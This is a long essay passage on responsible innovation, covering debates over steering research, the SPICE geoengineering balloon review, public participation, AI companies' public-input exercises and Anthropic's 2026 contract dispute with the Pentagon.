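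Bernal and Polanyi could therefore both have accepted the resource-allocation definition, but they disagreed about whether a problem deserves resources because of human need, as Bernal thought, or because of its scientific merit as judged by scientists, as Polanyi thought. Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bombs exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio programme and neither could think of a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity.

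The story is good evidence that the uses of a fundamental theory are hard to predict. It is weaker evidence against planning, because the bomb came from the Manhattan Project, one of the most tightly directed research programmes in history. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their goals forward by at least a decade, but he considers them bad models because each used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. Sustained support also helped solar power grow, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped. Sandberg adds that directed research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves an existing technology. Polanyi's argument is therefore stronger for discovery than for development. His jigsaw analogy also explains how to finish a puzzle quickly but not how to choose one, a choice that mattered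 a great deal to Bernal.

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher tried to give the public authority over the research agenda without putting each grant to a vote. He called science well-ordered if its agenda matches the one an ideal group of citizens' representatives would choose. The representatives begin with their own preferences, then revise them after experts explain what various lines of research might achieve and after hearing one another's needs. Kitcher calls these revised preferences "tutored". Experts then estimate how likely each line of research is to deliver what the group wants, and the group settles on a budget and a set of projects, by a vote if it cannot agree. The group also rules out morally unacceptable methods.

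The tutoring matters because people can't prioritize a disease or a promising technique they have never heard of. It also addresses Polanyi's worry that ignorant outsiders would run science, without making scientific merit the only basis for setting priorities.

Critics reply that Kitcher's group of ideal citizens is imaginary. The political theorist Mark Brown has argued that Kitcher pays too little attention to the institutions that represent real people. A funding agency could claim that ideal citizens would have chosen its programme, and actual citizens would have trouble proving it wrong. The procedure also needs experts to estimate the odds of success, which Polanyi thought impossible for the most original work. Kitcher's ideal is more useful for criticizing research priorities than for drawing up a budget. Almost any group that listened to the sick would give neglected diseases more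 resources than markets do, even if nobody could say exactly how much more.

### Research for societal challenges

The European Union has tried to steer research by directing part of its funding towards broad problems such as climate change and ageing. Von Schomberg and Hankins, in *Introduction to the International Handbook on Responsible Innovation*, argue that most public policies start from shared values, such as a high level of environmental protection, but that governments usually promote science and innovation as goals in themselves because they expect economic growth. This often produces innovations that nobody asked for. Von Schomberg and Hankins want governments, companies and civil society to work together on desirable goals that markets fail to deliver, and they see the United Nations' sustainable development goals as one source of agreed aims.

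The main objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of markets, and Jones calls it the most powerful critique of responsible innovation. In his summary, knowledge of what people want is scattered among millions of them, and only a market can gather it. On this view, entrepreneurs try things out, and success or failure in the market is the only test of whether an innovation is desirable. Jones accepts that markets are good at gathering information, but he doubts that they do enough to produce the innovations people need. When governments opened energy markets to more competition in the late twentieth century, energy research and development collapsed worldwide, just as the need for low-carbon power was becoming urgent.

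Steering can be useful without replacing the market. A government can pay for research on a problem that markets neglect, then let competing firms and their customers decide which solution works best. It still has to choose the problem, and almost any applicant can claim to be working on one as broad as "climate change" or "healthy ageing".

### Responsible stagnation

Writers on responsible innovation often use a four-box diagram that pairs "responsible" and "irresponsible" with "innovation" and "stagnation". Jones addresses irresponsible stagnation. He argues that people depend on technologies they cannot keep using indefinitely, so failing to replace them is irresponsible. His main example is artificial nitrogen fertiliser. By one estimate he cites, more than half the world's population would starve without it, but producing it relies on fossil fuels.

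De Saille and Medvecky (2016), in *Innovation for a steady state*, describe responsible stagnation, a possibility that most writers leave out. They mean deliberately slowing, redirecting or stopping the flow of new products to market when there are good reasons for concern, without asking people to stop inventing. They also object to treating economic growth as proof of social value. Freecycle, a network whose members give away things they no longer need, helps people and saves materials, but it would count as irresponsible if responsible innovation had to raise gross domestic product, because it may reduce sales.

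De Saille and Medvecky's examples include the 1970s pause in recombinant DNA research, the near-worldwide ban on cloning humans, and European rules to reduce the use of animals in experiments. Another is the clothing company Patagonia, which in 2011 advertised the environmental harm caused by one of its own jackets and urged people not to buy what they did not need. The first two have little to do with scarce resources, since scientists and governments were worried about safety and ethics. Patagonia fits the idea better, but de Saille and Medvecky acknowledge that it had freedom other firms may lack, because its customers already cared about the environment.

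*The Luddites' Veto*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, warns that responsible innovation would dramatically slow technological progress and cites "responsible stagnation" as evidence of its supporters' intentions. That is unfair to de Saille and Medvecky, who expect plenty of invention to continue, but the name they chose makes the mistake easy to make. Falkenberg raises a more serious problem in her review of a later book that the two wrote with several colleagues. The book is neutral about growth, yet it also calls for lower material consumption. If an economy cannot grow without putting more pressure on the environment, cutting consumption means shrinking the economy, and neutrality about growth is not enough. She also finds that the book does not explain what kind of economy could sustain its programme.

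### Protective technologies first

Differential technological development would change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Sandberg describes it as speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Some protective technologies, such as the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Others defend against it from outside, as new encryption methods would if quantum computers became able to break the current ones. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

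One argument for this approach is that technologies are often hard to ban. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it, and tend to fail when it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. If someone will eventually build most of what is possible, people may still be able to influence what comes first. Having more funders also makes it more likely that someone will back a useful safeguard. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the same calculation applies to ten laboratories that might each release something dangerous by mistake.

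Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that research funders, regulators and philanthropists could use the principle to set priorities. The main objection is that it is hard to know which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg concedes that such judgements are often unreliable, especially for general-purpose technologies, but thinks they are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the energy of a nuclear explosion.

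Even a correct choice may not provide enough protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that relying on defences would require them to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and that this is unlikely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a more hopeful argument. New technologies are usually expensive at first, so large groups such as governments can use them for defence before small groups can afford them for attack. This gives defenders a head start, but they have to use it before prices fall. Delaying the dangerous technologies is harder still, because it requires rivals to cooperate, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out.

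### A share for AI safety

One simple way to apply this principle to AI is to set aside a fixed share of resources. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Other fields have similar proposals, such as reserving 10% of biotechnology funding for social and ethical research.

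One third is a judgement rather than a calculation like the laboratory's. The right share depends on how much an additional researcher or computer would achieve in safety work compared with other work, and it would fall as safety research brought diminishing returns. But when the current share is only a few percent, an innovator can reasonably conclude that it should rise, even without knowing how far. A fixed minimum also lets outsiders check whether an innovator has met it.

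OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It said it would dedicate, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The promised amount would not grow as OpenAI secured more computing power. If a company has 100 units and promises 20, those 20 units are 20% of the total that day but only 2% once the total reaches 1,000.

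The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the company had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. These accounts agree with Leike's but don't measure what the team received.

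AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety, so most estimates use other measures, such as the number of papers or staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to classify research papers and found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. A count of papers leaves out unpublished work inside companies and gives a short paper the same weight as one reporting a huge experiment. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on other kinds of safety work, such as policy. He listed the organisations in the field and added up estimates of their staff, which leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere.

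The clearest figures on money come from funders' announcements. In February 2026 the British government said that £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, was available through the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. That total is what the government and its partners had promised, not money already spent. It covers only one fund and does not show how much of their own computing power AI companies use for safety.

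## Must innovators give others a say?

Under the stakeholder-engagement definition, a laboratory that studies an important problem and harms nobody is still not acting responsibly if it neither seeks out the people it means to help nor gives them a chance to change its plans.

Ubois concluded that specialisation can weaken a person's capacity for responsibility, because specialists mostly meet other specialists, who are likely to overlook the same things. One of his interviewees, Jeff Jonas, wrote software that finds hidden connections between people, first for Las Vegas casinos and later for national security. Ubois believes Jonas developed new methods of sharing and anonymising data because he had contact with people outside software. Jonas also used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids arbitrary arrest, as a guide to design. He reasoned that an arrest is arbitrary if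 it relies on a database that does not show who supplied each record and when, so a system must store this information to respect the declaration.

*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) gives three reasons to engage with outsiders, taken from the policy scholar Daniel Fiorino. People in a democracy may deserve a say in decisions that affect them, even if their say doesn't improve the decisions. Outsiders may also know or value things that experts have missed, which would improve the decisions. Finally, people may be more willing to accept a decision if they trust how it was made. However, an innovator who cares only about acceptance has little reason to change anything as long as people feel consulted.

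### Responsible innovation becomes a policy

Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, date the idea's public appearance in European Union policy to May 2011, when the European Commission invited experts to Brussels to help define it. At a second meeting that month, in London, the Commission's René von Schomberg circulated a working definition. He described responsible research and innovation as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society "become mutually responsive to each other" as they consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

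Mutual responsiveness requires the wheat laboratory to be ready to change its plans if farmers object, and the farmers to explain what they would want instead. To define "desirable", Von Schomberg looked to the aims in the EU's treaties, such as economic growth, sustainable development and a good environment, rather than leaving it entirely to whoever attends the meeting. Owen and colleagues point out that some of these aims conflict, so the people involved still have to choose between them.

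Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a more practical scheme in 2013, with four dimensions. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, gives short definitions of them:

- Anticipation means describing the effects an innovation might have, intended or not. The wheat breeders might write scenarios in which their wheat spreads to wild land or makes small farms dependent on one seed supplier.
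- Reflexivity means examining the assumptions and commitments behind the work. The breeders would ask why they are changing the wheat instead of helping farmers store water.
- Inclusion means deliberating with stakeholders, users and the wider public.
- Responsiveness means answering outsiders' questions and being flexible enough to adjust. The breeders would need the time, money and authority to alter or stop the project.

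The dimensions depend on one another. Fondazione Bassetti's *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), a review of the paper, quotes its warning against "piecemeal processes" that favour some dimensions over others. For example, a team that consults farmers after signing its last contract includes them too late to respond to what they say.

Funders adapted the list. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, told researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. These instructions are easier to follow, although "act" leaves open whose concerns researchers should act on. The European Commission moved further from the original list, organising its work around public engagement, open access to results, gender equality, ethics, science education and governance. Officials can check most of these fairly easily, but a project team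 could make its papers free to read and hire equal numbers of men and women without asking anyone whether its technology was a good idea.

Responsible research and innovation applied across all of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. A dedicated part of the programme, Science with and for Society, had about €460 million of the nearly €80 billion total, or roughly 0.6%. Von Schomberg and Hankins also report that China adopted responsible innovation as state policy in a five-year plan for science. They expected the next EU programme, Horizon Europe, to keep features such as letting citizens help set research agendas. The regulation that established Horizon Europe still mentions responsible research and innovation, but Science with and for Society has no direct successor.

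### The SPICE balloon

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed their framework while working alongside a British project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, or SPICE. Its scientists were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as those from large volcanic eruptions do. Cressey reports in *Canceled* that the EPSRC gave the project £1.6 million after a funding workshop in 2010.

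Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned an outdoor test. A balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a field in Norfolk, and a pump would send up 150 litres of water, about two bathtubs full. The water could not have affected the climate. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* explains that the team wanted to measure how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. The measurements would help the engineers check computer models and design a balloon that could release particles at twenty kilometres.

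The research councils withheld funding for the test until the project had passed a stage gate, a review it had to pass before it could continue. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. It met in June 2011 and applied five criteria, which Macnaghten lists with the results.

| What the SPICE team had to show | Result |
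|---|---|
| The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team could explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending more work |
| The team had described future uses and their effects, and would review them as new information emerged | Passed, pending more work |
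| The team had ways of finding out what the public and stakeholders thought of those uses and effects | Passed, pending more work |

An ordinary safety review might have stopped after the first two criteria. The others were about what the test could lead to, which was the main reason people objected to it. Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) identifies Macnaghten as the chair of the panel and Owen as the architect of the process, so their published accounts of it are not independent.

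The research councils commissioned *Public engagement on geoengineering research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) for evidence on the fifth criterion. It reports on workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, which 32 members of the public attended for a day and a half each. They learned about climate change and geoengineering on the first day and questioned one of the SPICE engineers on the second. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They also wanted work on international rules to begin immediately, and asked what would happen after the test. One thought it pointless to design a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles would work.

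These workshops covered only half of the fifth criterion. The panel said the team could continue preparing for the test but also had to speak to stakeholders such as environmental groups. In mid-September 2011 the team announced the test, due in October, and later that month the funders postponed it. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reports that the postponement followed a petition by 60 organisations, promoted by the environmental organisation ETC Group, which called the project "the Trojan Hose". In *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*, the project's leader, Watson (2011), denied that the protest caused the delay and said the decision came before the groups' letter arrived. The panel had asked for more engagement three months earlier, so there was a reason to delay even without the petition.

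The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson (2012), in *Testbed news*, gave three reasons. First, no international agreement governed such research, and he felt the test was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, an engineer on the team and an adviser at the funding workshop had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before SPICE existed, and the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Third, discussing these issues with stakeholders would take time, and the test became less useful as the project neared its end.

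Others involved emphasised different reasons for the cancellation. Hugh Hunt, the engineer named on the patent application, told Physics World (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*) that the EPSRC had not given permission and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Pidgeon and colleagues say the patent was the main cause. The adviser, Peter Davidson, told Cressey that the EPSRC knew before approving the project that he might have intellectual property. Cressey adds that nobody had suggested anyone acted improperly.

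The stage-gate review therefore contributed to the cancellation by causing delay, but neither the panel nor the members of the public at the workshops rejected the test. It is hard to say whether the test would have survived the patent dispute without that delay. The review's five criteria also left out the important question of who owned the technology. Several workshop participants had come closer to raising it when they said, without prompting, that they were suspicious of commercial interests.

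In *Nature* in November 2011, Macnaghten and Owen admitted that the framework should have existed before the project, and that nobody should have announced a test date before the project met the criteria. Watson broadly agreed but said that the team had announced the test to be open. He found it unfair that people then accused the team of secrecy.

Openness also set back a later American project. Harvard researchers planned to release particles from a balloon in an experiment called SCoPEx, but cancelled a test flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, opposed it. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* quotes a lead investigator who said that if they tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". Frumkin and Peng report in *Harvard geoengineering project abandoned* that Harvard abandoned the experiment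 in 2024. If consultation mainly gives opponents a chance to stop a project, some innovators will learn to avoid consulting. A funder can prevent this by requiring every project to consult, so that no team gains by keeping quiet. ARIA, a British funding agency, has made its governance requirements a condition for newer outdoor experiments, including two that would spray seawater to see how it affects clouds.

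### Informing, consulting and sharing control

"Giving people a say" can mean very different things. Sherry Arnstein, an American who had advised the federal government on citizen participation in city planning, arranged these meanings on a ladder of eight rungs in a 1969 article. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials pretend to involve people but aim to win them over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may learn about a plan, comment on it and even get a few seats on a committee, but officials can still ignore them. Citizens have real power over the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

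If the wheat laboratory sent farmers a leaflet about its field trials, it would be informing them. If it held a meeting, wrote down their objections and then decided for itself, it would be consulting them. If a committee on which farmers had half the seats had to approve the trials before they began, the laboratory would be sharing control.

By this standard, the SPICE workshops were consultation. The review panel included only one member from civil society, and the research councils kept control of the money. Owen and colleagues give an example nearer the top of the ladder. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, has a network of about 200 carers and people with dementia who help set its research priorities and sit on the panels that select grants.

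Arnstein's ladder helps people recognize consultations that give them no influence, but a higher rung is not always better. If a project needs the consent of ten groups, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A project that nearly everyone wants will therefore often fail. It also matters who shares control. Farmers on a committee might approve a wheat that raises both their income and the price of bread, while the people who buy the bread have no vote.

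A reasonable minimum for responsible innovation is that innovators consult others while they can still change their plans, say in advance which decisions are open, and explain afterwards why they rejected any advice. Responsible innovation does not require giving everybody a veto, but people who would bear a serious and irreversible risk have a stronger claim to share control than people who merely dislike the idea.

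### Can organisers get any answer they want?

Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. She told Ubois that most people who organise public participation have an anti-technology agenda, perhaps without knowing it. "You can get 'the public' to say anything," she said, depending on whom the organisers pick, what they tell participants first and what they ask. She preferred to work through professional societies, where people in a field can find allies and put pressure on companies from within.

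A hypothetical town of 1,000 people, half of whom support a new laboratory and half of whom oppose it, illustrates her point about selection. If 5% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents come to a public meeting, 25 supporters and 75 opponents will attend. An official who counted hands would conclude that three-quarters of the town was against the laboratory. Holding more meetings would not help, because the same kinds of people would attend.

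In 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on genetically modified crops. Respondents returned about 37,000 feedback forms, and more than half said that nobody should ever grow the crops in Britain. Soon afterwards, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed a more representative sample of the public and found that 36% opposed genetically modified food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the people who filled in the forms were clearly more hostile to genetic modification than the country as a whole.

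Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing participants themselves. Recruiters for the SPICE workshops approached people in public places without mentioning geoengineering. Outside experts checked the materials for accuracy, and the organisers avoided loaded descriptions, such as calling geoengineering an emergency measure or saying that it mimics nature. But Pidgeon and colleagues admit that no description of such a controversial subject is entirely neutral.

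We can also check whether organisers who ask different questions get similar answers. After the test was cancelled, Macnaghten reported on seven discussion groups that had spent more time on the politics of geoengineering. These groups worried that powerful countries would control the technology, that politicians would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions, and that nobody would know its effects until someone deployed it. But one participant was happy for researchers to pump water up a kilometre or two and became uneasy only about putting something into the atmosphere. This is close to the earlier workshops' findings. Peterson is right that organisers can influence the answers, but "anything" is an exaggeration.

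Careful recruitment leaves out the people who care most. Pidgeon and colleagues accept that inviting people with no strong views excludes campaigners, and justify this by arguing that campaigners do not represent the ordinary public. The SPICE team was supposed to consult such groups separately. A random panel is a good way to learn what people would think if they knew more about a subject, but an innovator who wants to find the strongest objection to a project would do better to ask its opponents.

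### Secrets and investors

Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, call the demand for transparency and mutual responsiveness highly naive when the innovator is a company. Companies profit from knowing what their competitors do not. If a firm told every stakeholder about its core technology, it could lose its reason for investing. Some firms even have an incentive to widen the knowledge gap, because they can attract money and public support by claiming more for a product than they can yet justify.

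Blok and Lemmens also argue that the investor alone is responsible for weighing an investment's risk against its reward. Campaign groups will not accept responsibility for a product whose effects nobody can predict, with good reason. A group that helps a company design a product that later does harm shares the blame and can no longer criticise the company with the same authority.

These are serious objections to making every decision jointly, but they matter less for consultation. The wheat laboratory can ask farmers what they need and what worries them without giving them the genetic sequence. When outsiders need confidential details, they can sign an agreement not to reveal them. Secrecy can also harm a project. The SPICE patent caused much more trouble because most of the team learned of it late, after they had all agreed not to profit from the results.

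The argument about investors is weaker, because they rarely bear all the risk. Suppose a group puts €10 million into a chemical plant, and an accident there could cost the neighbours €50 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the investors lose at most their €10 million. Risking their own money gives them a good claim to choose between two equally safe plants, but it doesn't entitle them to decide what danger the neighbours should accept.

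Even if a company willingly involves stakeholders, the outcome may not be better. Blok and Lemmens give the example of biofuels, which many stakeholders favoured because they were renewable and less polluting. When demand grew, farmers switched land from food crops to fuel crops, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. The case may also show that the wrong people took part, though it is far from certain that poor consumers would have predicted the rise in prices.

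### Disagreement and borrowed legitimacy

Many writers on participation hope that deliberation will lead to agreement, but the political theorist Chantal Mouffe has argued that every consensus excludes somebody and that democracies need ways for opponents to keep disagreeing. Blok and Lemmens make a similar point about power, arguing that whoever defines the problem also influences which solutions count and who is invited. If a meeting on sustainable farming starts with the question of which pesticide to use, that question already excludes the views of people who want to farm without pesticides.

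Consultation can also make a settled decision look democratic. At the Brussels workshop in 2011, a senior Commission official said that involving civil society early would help "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". That could mean learning about objections in time to act on them, or getting people used to a technology the Commission already wanted. Owen and colleagues recognised this danger and asked whether the new policy might only make existing goals easier to achieve.

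Innovators can best answer the charge that a consultation is a sham by showing people what it changed. They can publish the disagreements as well as the agreements, and include "do not build this" among the options. If no answer could have changed the plan, the consultation was publicity. But a consultation that changes nothing isn't always a sham, because participants sometimes agree with the original plan. Most people at the SPICE workshops, for example, agreed with the plan for the test.

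### Asking the public about AI models

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. They chose the participants to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and it wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one. The participants used an online platform called Polis to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

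The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then selected rules with support across the main opinion groups. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and their colleagues trained one model on each constitution (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

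Selecting rules with broad support also removed the most contentious ones. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the final constitution did not settle the matter. A model still has to respond when a user raises such a question, so its behaviour then depends on choices the public did not make.

The public's model was an experiment and did not become a product. Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

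OpenAI began by paying other people to invent methods for giving the public a say. In 2023 it received nearly 1,000 applications for its Democratic Inputs to AI programme and gave ten teams $100,000 each. It said at the start that the results would not bind the company, at least for the time being. One of the teams, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers difficult personal questions, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if the group had preferred someone else's values to their own.

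In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a more direct exercise, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries compared possible answers to contentious questions and explained which they preferred. OpenAI found that their preferences mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, its staff drafted possible changes, adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

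All these exercises were consultation in Arnstein's sense, because the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could influence how a model responds to a user, but the companies did not ask them whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it, which governments or armed forces could buy it, or how much risk other people should have to accept. Some of those decisions depend on confidential information, and 1,000 Americans have no obvious authority to make them for everyone else. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within a company, might see that information, but as experts rather than representatives of the public.

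An AI company could share some control without handing over these decisions. It could promise in advance to adopt any rule that won, say, 80% support in every major group of participants, unless it published a specific reason for refusing. Outsiders could then count how often the company kept its promise.

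## Must innovators refuse power?

An AI company can consult 1,000 people and still keep all its power. The refusal-of-power definition addresses power itself. Refusing power can mean not yielding to the powerful or not gathering power oneself, and these aims can conflict because an innovator usually needs some power to resist a government or a rich funder.

### Refusing to yield

Ubois interviewed Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who was happy to work with the American military as long as it did not restrict what he published. He avoided classified research but did not look down on colleagues who did it. His condition is narrow, since it leaves the military free to decide what to do with battlefield robots. But a funder that cannot stop a researcher from publishing cannot hide an unwelcome result, and outsiders can find mistakes or object to the whole project.

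Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at the University of California, Berkeley, advised innovators to scrutinise the role of money in their work to recognise the political agendas behind it. He had opposed a 1998 agreement under which the Swiss company Novartis gave a Berkeley department $25 million over five years. In 2001 he and David Quist reported in *Nature* that DNA from genetically modified maize had spread into traditional varieties in Mexico. Critics attacked their methods, and *Nature* announced in 2002 that the evidence did not justify publication. Berkeley denied Chapela tenure in 2003, then granted it in 2005. His supporters suspected the influence of the biotechnology industry, but some of the scientific criticism was serious. Researchers who resist funders can still be wrong, so they still need other scientists to check their work.

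Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, refused more than Arkin did. A researcher working on guided missiles had asked him for a paper he wrote for the American government during the war. Wiener argued in his reply, which *The Atlantic* published in January 1947, that after Hiroshima, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He expected the missiles to kill civilians indiscriminately. He also pointed out that the researcher could ask the government for the paper, so he can hardly have expected his refusal to stop the work. Although Arkin insisted on publishing while Wiener withheld his paper, both wanted some control over what happened to their knowledge. Withholding a paper prevents others from checking it, and Wiener admitted that he was censoring himself.

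Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. The authorities agreed on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience, and the others finished the bomb without him. He spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

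Google's employees had more success by acting together. In 2018 they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest did not keep the technology from the military, because the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

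### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began as an argument over a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

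In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this ability, and he called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current AI was too unreliable to control them. Only the surveillance limit is mainly about power, as the weapons limit has more to do with downstream effects, namely Anthropic's fear that Claude would make fatal mistakes.

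Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. But he would not "let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, the American news site Common Dreams reported. The two sides seemed to disagree less about how the military should use Claude than about who should decide.

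On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He refused the demand and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

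Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

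Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. The two courts later reached opposite results.

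| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated its right to due process | Made no difference to the outcome |
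| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence slim, since its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the government didn't trust the company, largely because of its statements to the press. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority considered them irrelevant under the broader law. The majority found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces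 its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

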